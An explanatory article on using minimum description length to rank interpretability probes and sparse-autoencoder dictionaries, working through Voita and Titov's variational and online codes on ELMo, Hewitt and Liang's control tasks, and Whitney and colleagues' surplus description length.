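# Choosing interpretability probes and feature dictionaries by description length

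## Code length, probes and sparse dictionaries

The minimum description length (MDL) principle favours the statistical model that lets a sender transmit both the model and the data in the fewest bits. Jorma Rissanen published the idea in 1978, and statisticians have mostly used it to decide how complicated a model a data set can support. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have since used code length to rank the many rival descriptions of a network that their methods produce. It is still disputed whether the ranking reflects the network or the settings of the method that produced it.

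### Activations and probes

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called the activation, or representation, of the input at that layer. A language model computes one activation per layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 unlabeled entries.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a known property from a frozen network's activations. Suppose annotators have tagged every word in a set of sentences with its part of speech. The researcher runs the sentences through the network, stores each word's activation, and fits a classifier to predict the tags from the activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a score for each tag, adds a constant to each score, and converts the scores into probabilities over the tags. A multi-layer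 perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more hidden layers, so it can pick up patterns that no single weighted sum captures. The probe family is the set of models from which the researcher chooses the probe.

Accuracy, the obvious score for a probe, separates the families poorly. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear, one-hidden-layer and two-hidden-layer probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. The probes had to choose among 45 part-of-speech tags, and they scored 97.2, 97.3 and 97.3 per cent. If an activation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, so a high score may reflect the probe more than the representation. A high score also does not show that the network uses the property. Barez, Wu and colleagues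 (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a property named in advance. Structure that nobody has named is hard to find by inspecting neurons one at a time, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they mix several concepts. A monosemantic unit would track only one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue.

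Their alternative was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_D(x)·d_D

Here *b* is a fixed offset, each *d* is a direction in activation space, and each *f*(*x*) is a coefficient, which is zero for most directions on any given input. The encoder computes the coefficients by subtracting the offset from the activation, multiplying by a matrix, adding a constant to each result and replacing negative values with zero. The decoder then adds up the directions, weighted by their coefficients. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and the number of directions, *D*, is its size, or width. A learned feature is one entry in the dictionary, meaning a direction together with the rule for when it is active.

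Training balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity by minimising the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, plus a constant λ times a penalty on the coefficients. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of learned features active on one input, small. But L0 changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it. The standard SAE therefore penalises L1, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Barez and colleagues explain that SAE training usually also holds every direction at unit length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the coefficients and stretching the directions to compensate, without switching off any features. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest coefficients.

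Researchers have to choose λ and *D*. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on a layer of 512 neurons, with widths from 512 to 131,072, and the learned features changed with the width. In feature splitting, several narrower features replace one broad learned feature, usually as the dictionary grows. The number of features specific to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, rose from one at width 512 to three at 4,096 and many more at 16,384.

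Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that researchers choose a dictionary's width without knowing how many features the trained network has. The usual scores do not show which width is right. Their survey describes an experiment on networks trained on board games, where the state of the board provides known properties to test against. Dictionaries of width 8,192 captured those properties better than dictionaries of width 4,096, but scores that ignore the board could not distinguish the two sizes.

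Classical results show that dictionary learning can recover the directions that generated a set of activations, up to their order and scale, if the activations are sparse combinations of those directions and the directions overlap little. Barez and colleagues think substantial overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. With substantial overlap, several quite different sparse combinations can produce the same activation, so a low reconstruction error is not enough to choose between them.

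### Probability as code length

Models are linked to bits through codes, which give each possible message a string of 0s and 1s called a codeword. If Alice sends Bob messages without separators, no codeword may be the beginning of another, or Bob could not tell where one stops. The codeword 0 therefore rules out half of all longer strings, a two-bit codeword rules out a quarter, and a codeword of *k* bits rules out a fraction 2⁻ᵏ. These fractions cannot add up to more than one.

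Probabilities obey the same limit, so codeword lengths can be matched to them. An event of probability *p* gets a codeword of −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8 and about 0.15 bits for 0.9. Fractions of a bit make sense because Alice encodes long sequences as a whole, so rounding adds at most one bit in total. Conversely, any code with lengths *L* implies a probability of 2⁻ᴸ for each message, even if its designer didn't have probabilities in mind. Choosing a code therefore means assuming a distribution, and the code is shortest on average when that distribution is the real one.

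Alice and Bob must agree on the code before they see the data. Otherwise, as Grünwald notes in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, they could design a code that sends the data as a single 1. If the code is fixed beforehand, the chance of compressing a run of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million.

Alice wants to send Bob the labels for ten words, each a noun or a verb. Both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and we assume for now that they share a trained probe. Without the probe, she needs one bit per label, or ten bits in total. With it, each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. In this example, the probe picks the right label for nine of the words and the wrong one for the tenth, with the same confidence each time.

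| Probability given to the chosen label | Bits for the nine correct choices | Bits for the one wrong choice | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no probe) | 9.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.6 | 6.63 | 1.32 | 7.95 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | 3.32 | 4.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 6.64 | 6.77 |

The probes with confidence 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 all have an accuracy of 90 per cent, but their longest and shortest code lengths differ by more than three bits. The probe with confidence 0.9 has the shortest, because its confidence matches its accuracy. The code length is the sum of −log₂ *p* over the correct labels, which is the cross-entropy loss that programmers minimise when they train a classifier. Most software uses natural logarithms, so it reports a number about 0.69 times as large.

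### Paying for the model

In practice Bob does not have the trained probe, and Alice has to get it to him somehow. In a two-part code she first sends the model and then the data encoded with its help:

total length = L(model) + L(data given model)

If the best probe in the table took 6 bits to describe, the total would be 10.69 bits, and Alice would use fewer bits by sending the ten labels directly. With a thousand labels and the same error rate, the probe would reduce the total from 1,000 bits to about 475. The MDL principle is to choose the model with the smallest total. Grünwald illustrates it with curves fitted to a scatter of points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to encode, while a polynomial that passes through every point leaves no errors but needs a long list of coefficients. The smallest total lies somewhere between. He describes MDL as a strategy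 for finding regularity in data, and says it assumes neither that simple models are more likely to be true nor that a true model exists.

Of the two terms, the model's length depends more on arbitrary choices than the data's does. Once the model assigns probabilities, −log₂ *p* is the only reasonable code length for the data. But a given model may be short under one code and very long under another, and Grünwald warns that the procedure is then "in danger of becoming arbitrary". For a probe, Alice and Bob must agree on a precision for each weight and on a prior, the distribution they assume for the weights before training. Each doubling of the precision adds a bit per weight. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the designer of any two-part code for neural networks has similar freedom, and that the prior determines how long a set of weights appears to be. The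 invariance theorem limits the effect of such choices, but only for very long data and general-purpose programming languages. Later versions of MDL still require a choice of this kind. In the overview by Grünwald and Roos (2019), *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, more general "luckiness functions" replace priors.

An inefficient code for a probe's weights can make them dominate the total description length. The larger MLP probe that Hewitt and Liang trained on ELMo has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and roughly two million weights, which take about 66 million bits at 32 bits each. Sending all 950,028 training labels without a probe takes only about 5.2 million bits, at log₂ 45 or about 5.5 bits per tag. Researchers who measure probes by description length therefore use either a variational code, which uses fewer bits for weights that can be imprecise, or an online code, which never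 sends the weights.

### Two uses in interpretability

The first use is in probing. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed replacing a probe's accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This total counts the bits for the labels and, directly or indirectly, for the probe, but not for the activations. On average, having the activations can't save more bits than the mutual information between activations and labels, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. But a representation can contain all the information about a property in a form that only an elaborate probe can extract. Because the total includes the probe, it measures how easily the labels can be read from the activations, or what Voita and Titov call the "amount of effort".

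In dictionary learning, the activations are the message. Alice sends the coefficients of the active features, and Bob runs the decoder to get an approximate reconstruction. This code is lossy, whereas the tutorial's version of MDL deals only with lossless codes. A lossy code has both a rate, which is the length of the code sent, and a distortion, which is the error left after reconstruction. A low rate alone means little, since sending nothing gives a rate of zero. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) therefore fix a tolerance for the error and choose the SAE with the shortest description among those that stay within it.

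They also give a rough upper bound on the rate. Naming one active feature out of *D* takes log₂ *D* bits and sending its coefficient takes *B* bits, so one activation costs at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For a published GPT-2 dictionary with an L0 of 65, a width of 25,000 and 7 bits per coefficient, the bound is 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison somewhat overstates the dictionary's advantage because its reconstruction explains only 93 per cent of the variance, as the paper acknowledges.

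The formula shows why sparsity alone is a poor guide. A dictionary can always reach an L0 of 1 by giving every possible activation its own entry, but it is then a lookup table that explains nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that such a table for GPT-2, with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, would need 13,993 bits per token. They seem to have multiplied the 7 bits by the 1,999 needed to identify the entry. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the SAE's code but shorter than the raw numbers. Widening a dictionary lengthens the code only slightly. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary to 50,000 entries adds one bit per active feature, so the wider dictionary gives a shorter code if it lowers L0 from 65 to 62 or less.

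None of these figures includes the decoder, which Alice sends only once. At 8 bits per weight, a decoder with 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each takes about 154 million bits. That is negligible when spread over a billion tokens, but over 100,000 tokens it is more than the coefficients take.

Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried to choose the SAE that minimised the total information of the autoencoder and the data together. They dropped the idea because the total did not generally track either sparsity or how interpretable the features seemed to them. Runs with hundreds of features active at once could have a lower total than much sparser runs because they reconstructed the activations more accurately. Comparing dictionaries at equal error removes this advantage, but the researcher still has to decide how much error to allow.

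## Part-of-speech tags against random labels in ELMo

MDL probing began with Voita and Titov's experiments on ELMo, an early language model that is small by today's standards. Hewitt and Liang had pointed out a year earlier that probes could learn meaningless tags nearly as well as real parts of speech, and Voita and Titov were trying to solve this problem.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang made the meaningless tags by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, with common tags chosen more often. Each word had the same tag in every sentence, so "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb everywhere it appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, since the tags of the words in its training data don't help predict the tags of other words.

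The linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but scored 71.2 and 92.8 per cent respectively on the control tags. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on control tags. They advised researchers to prefer selective probes, because a probe that can memorise most of a set of random tags may have memorised the real ones too. Shrinking both hidden layers of a larger probe from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.2 to 15.4 points and lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the usual way to constrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

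A researcher who follows this advice has to search for a good setting by hand, and the result can still be unclear. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents parts of speech better.

Voita and Titov proposed using bits to measure how hard it is for a probe to memorise labels. To memorise thousands of arbitrary tags, a probe needs many precise weights, which the variational code measures, and many examples, which the online code measures.

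### The variational code

In the variational code, Alice sends Bob the probe's weights, but only as precisely as the labels require. The two of them agree beforehand on a prior α for the weights. Training then gives Alice a distribution β over weights that would all do about equally well, where ordinary training would give her a single value for each weight. The total length is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_θ∼β [ Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

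θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for an activation and yᵢ for its label. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far β is from the prior and gives the code length of the weights in bits. The second term is the expected code length of the labels when Alice draws the weights from β.

Suppose the prior for one weight is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and β is a bell curve centred on 1. The weight takes about 6.6 bits to encode if β has a standard deviation of 0.01, and about 3.3 bits if it is 0.1. If the weight makes no difference to the labels, β can equal the prior, and the weight takes 0 bits.

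The weights can be sent in so few bits because of the bits-back argument from coding theory. Alice uses a string of random bits to draw exact weights from β, and sends those weights encoded under the prior. Once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can rerun the training, reconstruct β and work out which random bits Alice used. She can therefore use those bits to carry another message, so she subtracts them from the code length of the weights. A broader β uses more random bits in the draw, so she subtracts more.

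Training a variational probe minimises this total directly. Voita and Titov chose a prior that also prunes neurons that do not reduce the total, so they could inspect the probe's remaining architecture.

### The online code

In the online code, Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its training algorithm and the random seed. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second block. They then train a new probe on both blocks, and so on to the end of the data. With K possible labels and blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the length is

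L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and θᵢ are the weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Here is an example with 1,000 labels of two kinds:

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | none | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 201 to 400 | 200 | 0.4 | 80 |
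| 401 to 1,000 | 400 | 0.2 | 120 |
| Total | | | 360 |

Without a probe, Alice would need 1,000 bits. She would need 520 bits with a representation from which the probe learned nothing until it had 400 labels, even if the last block still took 0.2 bits per label. The online code is therefore shorter when the representation lets a probe learn from fewer labels, and its length also depends on the amount of data.

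Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1 per cent of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total used so far, so the last block was half of the data set. The online code needs only an ordinary probe and some retraining, whereas the variational code needs a special kind of probe and a different loss.

### Real tags and control tags

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's data, using a probe known to have low selectivity, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 of ELMo is its word embedding, which gives each word the same vector wherever it occurs. Layers 1 and 2 add information from the rest of the sentence. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,200 kilobits (kbits).

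| Layer | Tags | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) | Hidden units left after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | real | 93.7 | 163 | 173 | 33 and 49 |
| 0 | control | 96.3 | 267 | 302 | 214 and 137 |
| 1 | real | 97.5 | 85 | 96 | 55 and 35 |
| 1 | control | 91.9 | 470 | 515 | 272 and 260 |
| 2 | real | 97.3 | 103 | 115 | 75 and 41 |
| 2 | control | 89.4 | 612 | 717 | 308 and 481 |

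At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the control tags than on the real ones, but the control tags took more bits. Voita and Titov conclude that code length is right here and accuracy is wrong. Accuracy does correctly show, however, that the control tags are easier to predict at layer 0. A word's embedding determines its control tag, whereas "walk" has the same embedding as a noun and as a verb. The mistake would be to infer that the embeddings represent random tags better than they represent parts of speech. Code length does not support that inference because real tags follow patterns that many words share, and a small probe can learn these from few examples.

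The pruned probes show the same difference. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 664 of its 1,024 inputs and 90 hidden units, leaving about 40,000 of two million weights. The probe for control tags kept about 307,000 weights.

At layers 1 and 2, the codes for the random control labels are more than five times as long as the codes for the part-of-speech tags. At layer 0, they are only 1.6 times as long with the variational code and 1.7 times as long with the online code, so Voita and Titov's description of them as at least twice as long does not hold there.

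They then repeated the experiment with ten probe settings, combining one or two hidden layers with widths from 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, all but the two narrowest probes were more accurate on the control tags than on the real ones. Both codes were shorter for the real tags in all ten settings. Code lengths for the real tags also varied little across settings. At layer 1, they ranged from 82 to 85 kbits for the variational code and from 87 to 96 kbits for the online code.

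The codes for control tags were much less stable. At layer 1 the online code ranged from 477 to 790 kbits. The narrowest probes, which have less capacity to memorise, had the longest codes. The two tasks ranked in the same order in every setting, but the size of the gap between them varied. All ten settings used multi-layer perceptrons, so the test does not cover linear probes.

The last check varied the random seed used to train the probe. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48 per cent at layer 1 and 97.31 at layer 2. With another it was 97.38 and 97.48, which reverses the order. Over five seeds, the layers' code lengths differed clearly, and layer 1's was always the shortest. This gives an answer to the question Hewitt and Liang left open, but the opposite of the one their selectivity scores suggest.

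### Whether the two codes agree

The two codes rank the table's six rows in the same order. Voita and Titov take this as a sign that a probe's ability to succeed with few examples and its ability to succeed with a small architecture both reflect the strength of the regularity linking representation and labels.

The second experiment, a harder test, compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained embeddings but had random matrices in place of all the weights above them. The tasks covered parts of speech (on a different data set), phrase types, grammatical dependencies, named entities, semantic roles such as agent, coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) and SemEval, a small set of relations between nouns. Each cell gives the code length in kbits, first for the trained network and then for the random one.

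| Task | Layer 1, variational | Layer 1, online | Layer 2, variational | Layer 2, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 | 252 / 273 | 216 / 294 |
| Phrase types | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 | 719 / 875 | 680 / 1,074 |
| Dependencies | 80 / 103 | 74 / 106 | 94 / 103 | 82 / 106 |
| Entities | 27 / 34 | 27 / 35 | 30 / 34 | 26 / 35 |
| Semantic roles | 228 / 306 | 212 / 365 | 272 / 306 | 245 / 363 |
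| Coreference | 50.3 / 54.5 | 51 / 65 | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |
| SemEval relations | 8.0 / 9.7 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 8.4 / 9.7 | 8.6 / 11.7 |

The online code is shorter for the trained network in all 14 comparisons. The variational code is shorter for the trained network in 13, but for coreference at layer 2 it is shorter for the random network. A researcher who used only the variational code would conclude that training made this layer slightly worse for coreference than random weights, while the online code shows a clear benefit from training.

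The accuracies suggest that this is because variational training missed something in the trained network that ordinary training found. For coreference at layer 2, ordinary probes scored 92.2 per cent on the trained network and 90.4 on the random one, while variational probes scored 90.3 and 90.5. If variational training did miss something, the code length reflects how the probe was trained as well as the representation.

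The two codes also rank the layers differently on some tasks. The variational code is shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2 for all seven tasks, and Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse for all of them. But the online code is shorter at layer 2 for entities (26 against 27 kbits) and SemEval relations (8.6 against 8.8), and accuracy on both tasks is also higher at layer 2. These differences are small, and the seed test did not cover these tasks, so they may be noise. The difference in rankings for coreference is harder to attribute to noise, because the online code lengths differ by 10 kbits out of 65.

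Even with random weights, the layers above the embedding layer shortened the variational code for parts of speech, from 483 kbits to 273. Random matrices mix in information about neighbouring words, and a probe can use it. A short code is therefore weak evidence that a network learned a property in training unless the researcher also measures an untrained copy.

The agreement between the variational and online codes on ELMo's tags surprised Voita and Titov, because earlier work had found that the two gave very different lengths. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, encoded the labels of image data sets with whole image classifiers instead of probes. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the labels took 199 kbits without a model, 22.2 with the variational code and 4.1 with the online code. For the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, the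 figures were 166, 89.0 and 45.3. The variational code was longer on both sets, even though variational training minimises that code's length and ordinary training does not.

In theory there was no reason to expect such a gap. For a well-behaved model with *d* parameters and *n* labels, the online code and the exact Bayesian code that the variational code approximates both come to

n H(Y | X) + (d/2) log₂ n

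plus a constant, where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about a label that remains when the input is known. But the result rests on strong assumptions that deep networks usually break. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimiser may fail to find the best β, or that no β of the simple form they used (an independent bell curve for each weight) comes close to the ideal one. It is also possible that the exact Bayesian code is itself long. They tried several priors and got similar results, so they doubt that the prior is to blame.

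Voita and Titov speculate that the particular variational method caused the gap. Their method was different, but so were their data and network sizes, so this remains a guess without a test of both methods on the same task.

The online code has its own weakness, which Blier and Ollivier call the catch-up phenomenon. A large network may predict badly when it has seen few examples, and the extra bits Alice sends during that period stay in the total. One of their CIFAR-10 networks beat uniform guessing on new labels after 1,000 examples, but its total code length did not fall below the uniform code's until 5,000. Alice can reduce the excess by switching between models as the data grow.

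### The cost of a model that nobody sends

Alice never sends any weights in the online code, but by the end Bob can train the final probe himself. Blier and Ollivier therefore subtract the final model's loss on the labels from the length of the online code, and interpret the difference as the information that the weights contain about the data. In the example with 1,000 labels, suppose a probe trained on all of them would encode them at 0.15 bits each, or 150 bits in total. The other 210 of the 360 bits are then the model part of the code. Voita and Titov split their online codes this way and, as with the variational code, found a much larger model part for control tags than for real ones.

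In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), the model's description length is the area between the curve of loss on new examples, plotted against the number of examples seen so far, and the level at which that curve settles. By this definition, a simple model is one that a learner acquires from few examples.

The answer depends on which final loss one subtracts. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the loss on held-out data, to measure how much a language model learns from fine-tuning that carries over to new cases. A network that has memorised 1,000 random binary labels has a training loss near zero, so subtracting the training loss gives the model a description length of about 1,000 bits. On held-out examples the network can only guess. If it was not overtrained, its held-out loss is about one bit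 per label, and subtracting that instead gives a result near zero. Control tags fall in between, since a memorised tag stays correct for new occurrences of the same word.

Until recently it was only an intuition that the excess over the training loss measures the cost of the weights. Every bit that Alice sends encodes a label, and none of them belongs to a description of the probe. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, published a theorem that makes the connection precise. They call the excess the prequential regret ("prequential" is another name for the online code) and prove that, under a condition given below,

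E[L_online − L_final] ≥ I(Y; θ | X) + E[KL(P ‖ Q_online)]

The first term on the right is the mutual information between the labels and the trained weights, given the inputs. It equals the average code length of the weights, after the bits-back deduction, in a code matched to the training algorithm. That code gives short descriptions to weights that the algorithm would often produce on these inputs if the labels varied as they do in the real data. The second term is the number of extra bits Alice sends because the online predictions Q differ from the true distribution P. Neither term can be negative, so the expected regret is at least the average code length of the weights.

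This supports Voita and Titov's way of splitting the online code, but only as an upper bound. Two representations could have different regrets because the probe made poor early predictions on one of them, even if the final weights took the same number of bits to encode. The theorem also does not explain why the two codes agree. The variational code measures the description length of the weights under a prior that Alice and Bob choose, while the theorem uses a distribution that depends on the training algorithm and has no known formula for realistic networks.

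The condition requires the trained model to give the training labels at least as much probability as could someone who knew the inputs, the training algorithm and the final weights. Yang and colleagues cannot check this directly, but they expect it to fail when a model fits its data poorly, and also when it memorises the labels so thoroughly that they can almost be recovered from the weights. Probes trained on control tags may well memorise this thoroughly.

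The experiments used image classifiers. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training loss and test loss. In a second set of 99 networks, three had a negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on any description length. All three had fitted their training data badly.

### MDL probes in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly used the online code and report its length as a ratio to that of the uniform code, so that results from data sets of different sizes can be compared. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, trained probes to predict the gender of the people described in 396,347 short biographies. They probed each layer of BERT and several similar models, and compared the results with those from the same layer of a network with random weights.

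Gender was easiest to extract at the final layer in every model. A little before that layer, however, the random network gave a shorter code than the trained models. The paper interprets this as a sign that the trained models first suppress information about gender and later rebuild it. It also reports that some methods for removing bias reduced the bias in the model's output but made gender easier to extract from the layers.

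*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) used the online code to rank highlight explanations, which score each word of a prompt for its influence on the answer. The probe used the five highest scores to predict whether the model had answered from the supplied text or from memory. A shorter code means the explanation makes the model's behaviour easier to predict. Two widely used methods, one based on gradients and one on attention weights, did poorly on this measure and on a related measure of mutual information.

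Other studies also use random labels but assign them differently. In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) probed networks trained to inflect words in seven languages for features of speech sounds, such as voicing. Vowel harmony, a rule that makes the vowels of a word match, was easier to extract from the encoder's output than from the embeddings of single sounds. As a control, they shuffled the labels, and no shuffled set took fewer bits than the uniform code.

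Shuffling the labels is a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's if it gives each item its own random label. A probe then has nothing to learn except how frequent each label is. Blier and Ollivier prove that when labels are uniformly random, any code has at most a tiny chance of saving even a few dozen bits. Shuffling can therefore reveal a faulty set-up, but it cannot show whether a probe has succeeded by memorising. Hewitt and Liang give every occurrence of a word the same random tag, so a probe can memorise the tags, and at layer 1 of ELMo they compress about tenfold.

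*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues, 2026) used random labels in the same way on a small version of Chronos, Amazon's model for forecasting time series. The researchers gave the model pure sine waves and trained probes to tell whether the frequency was above or below a threshold. In all four decoder blocks, the code for the true labels was close to zero bits long, while the code for random labels was no shorter than the uniform code.

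They also tested whether the model uses the information. They erased from the activations all the information a linear probe could use to tell low frequencies from high ones, then had the model continue the waves. The typical error in frequency rose from 137.7 Hz to at most 140.8 Hz, and it fell to 134.3 Hz when they erased the information at the output layer alone. Even before the erasure, the model generated most frequencies badly, although a probe could recover them from its decoder almost perfectly.

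## How the probe and the amount of data change the ranking of representations

Voita and Titov ranked ELMo's layers on a single data set of about 950,000 tags. The length of the online code depends on the amount of data, so the ranking of two representations can too. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found cases where the best representation on a small data set is no longer the best on a large one.

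### Curves that cross

Whitney and colleagues plot a probe's loss on new examples against the number of labels it has trained on. The online code length for *n* labels is the area under this curve up to *n*. If the probe is flexible enough, the curve settles at the uncertainty that no probe could remove, and this level determines the mutual information. If the curves of two representations cross, which one ranks higher can depend on the size of the data set.

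In their extreme case, which is artificial, each input is a string of *d* bits, and the label records whether a fixed, unknown subset of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. One representation is a copy of the label with random errors in, say, one case out of ten. A probe can use it immediately but never exceeds 90 per cent accuracy. The other representation is the raw string. A learner that solves linear equations gets almost nothing from it until it has seen about *d* examples, and then predicts nearly every label correctly. The noisy copy therefore ranks higher on small data sets and the raw string on large ones. This ranking also depends on the learner, since a neural probe trained in the usual way may never find the rule.

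The ranking also changed on MNIST's handwritten digits. Whitney and colleagues compared the raw pixels with two learned representations. One was the last hidden layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The other came from a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress each digit into eight numbers and reconstruct the digit from them. The probes had two hidden layers of 512 units. Losses and code lengths are in nats, the natural-logarithm unit (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

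| Labels | Measure | CIFAR-10 features | Pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Loss per label | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 60 | Online code | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| 31,936 | Loss per label | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 31,936 | Online code | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |

With 60 labels, the autoencoder has the shortest code, and the code for the pixels is longer than the 138 nats Alice would need without a probe. With 31,936 labels, the code for the CIFAR-10 features is less than half as long as either of the others. The ranking by code length also changes more slowly than the ranking by loss. By 31,936 labels, the pixels have a lower loss than the autoencoder, but their code is still slightly longer because it includes their high losses on the early labels. At the losses reached by then, the pixels would need a few thousand more labels before their code became shorter than the autoencoder's.

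ELMo's layers behaved similarly. With 461 tags the word-embedding layer had the shortest code, and with 474,838 tags layer 1 did.

### Fixing the loss instead of the sample size

Suppose sending *n* labels takes 100 + 0.3*n* bits with representation X and 1,000 + 0.2*n* bits with representation Y. X takes fewer bits to learn from but leaves more uncertainty about each label. With 5,000 labels, X needs 1,600 bits and Y needs 2,000. With 9,000 labels, both need 2,800 bits. With 20,000 labels, Y needs fewer bits than X, 5,000 compared with 6,100.

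Sending a label takes, on average, at least as many bits as the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known, so *n* labels take at least *n* H(Y | R) bits, where Y is the label and R is the representation. If any uncertainty remains, the description length grows without bound as labels are added. On a large data set, it mainly reflects the final loss and is a poor measure of how hard the task was to learn.

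Whitney and colleagues therefore ask the researcher to choose a tolerance ε, the loss at which the task counts as solved. If L(i) is the expected loss on new examples after training on i labels, their two measures are

surplus description length = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over all i from 1 to infinity

ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

The surplus description length is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at ε. The sample complexity is the point where the curve reaches that line. If each probe guesses, using 1 bit per label, until it learns the task after 143 labels for X and 1,250 for Y, the results match the totals above to within rounding.

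| Tolerance (bits per label) | Surplus for X (bits) | Surplus for Y (bits) | Labels needed for X | Labels needed for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 86 | 750 | 143 | 1,250 |
| 0.25 | infinite | 938 | never enough | 1,250 |

A tolerance ε of 0.25 rules X out, because its loss never gets below 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.4, X is easily the better choice. As long as there are enough labels to reach the tolerance, the result no longer depends on the size of the data set, but it does depend on ε. This is an improvement because researchers can set ε according to what they want from the representation, while the size of a data set is often arbitrary. Whitney and colleagues suggest that engineers take ε from their system's specification. For research benchmarks, they suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as ε.

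If the labels run out before the loss reaches the tolerance ε, the method gives only a lower bound on the surplus. On MNIST, with ε set to 0.1 nats, 60 labels gave only lower bounds. With 31,936 labels, the surplus was 261 nats for the CIFAR-10 features and 1,837 for the pixels. The autoencoder never reached the tolerance, so its surplus is known only to be at least 1,705 nats. It could therefore be higher or lower than the pixels' surplus, although the pixels have lower sample complexity.

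The surplus figures for ELMo look too small. Layer 1's code took 52,649 nats for 474,838 tags, so at a tolerance of 0.1 its surplus should be at least 5,165 nats, but the paper gives 2,765. The two numbers may come from estimates of the curve at different data sizes. Layer 1 has the smallest surplus either way.

Whitney and colleagues also define a version of the surplus in which ε equals the true remaining uncertainty, and state that it is bounded. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, argue that it goes to infinity for probes with continuous weights, because unlimited data would determine the weights to unlimited precision. This is consistent with the previous section's formula for well-behaved models, in which a model with *d* parameters has an excess loss of about *d*/(2*i*) nats at label *i*. These terms add up to infinity, though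 slowly. The surplus is finite only if ε is somewhat above the level where the curve settles.

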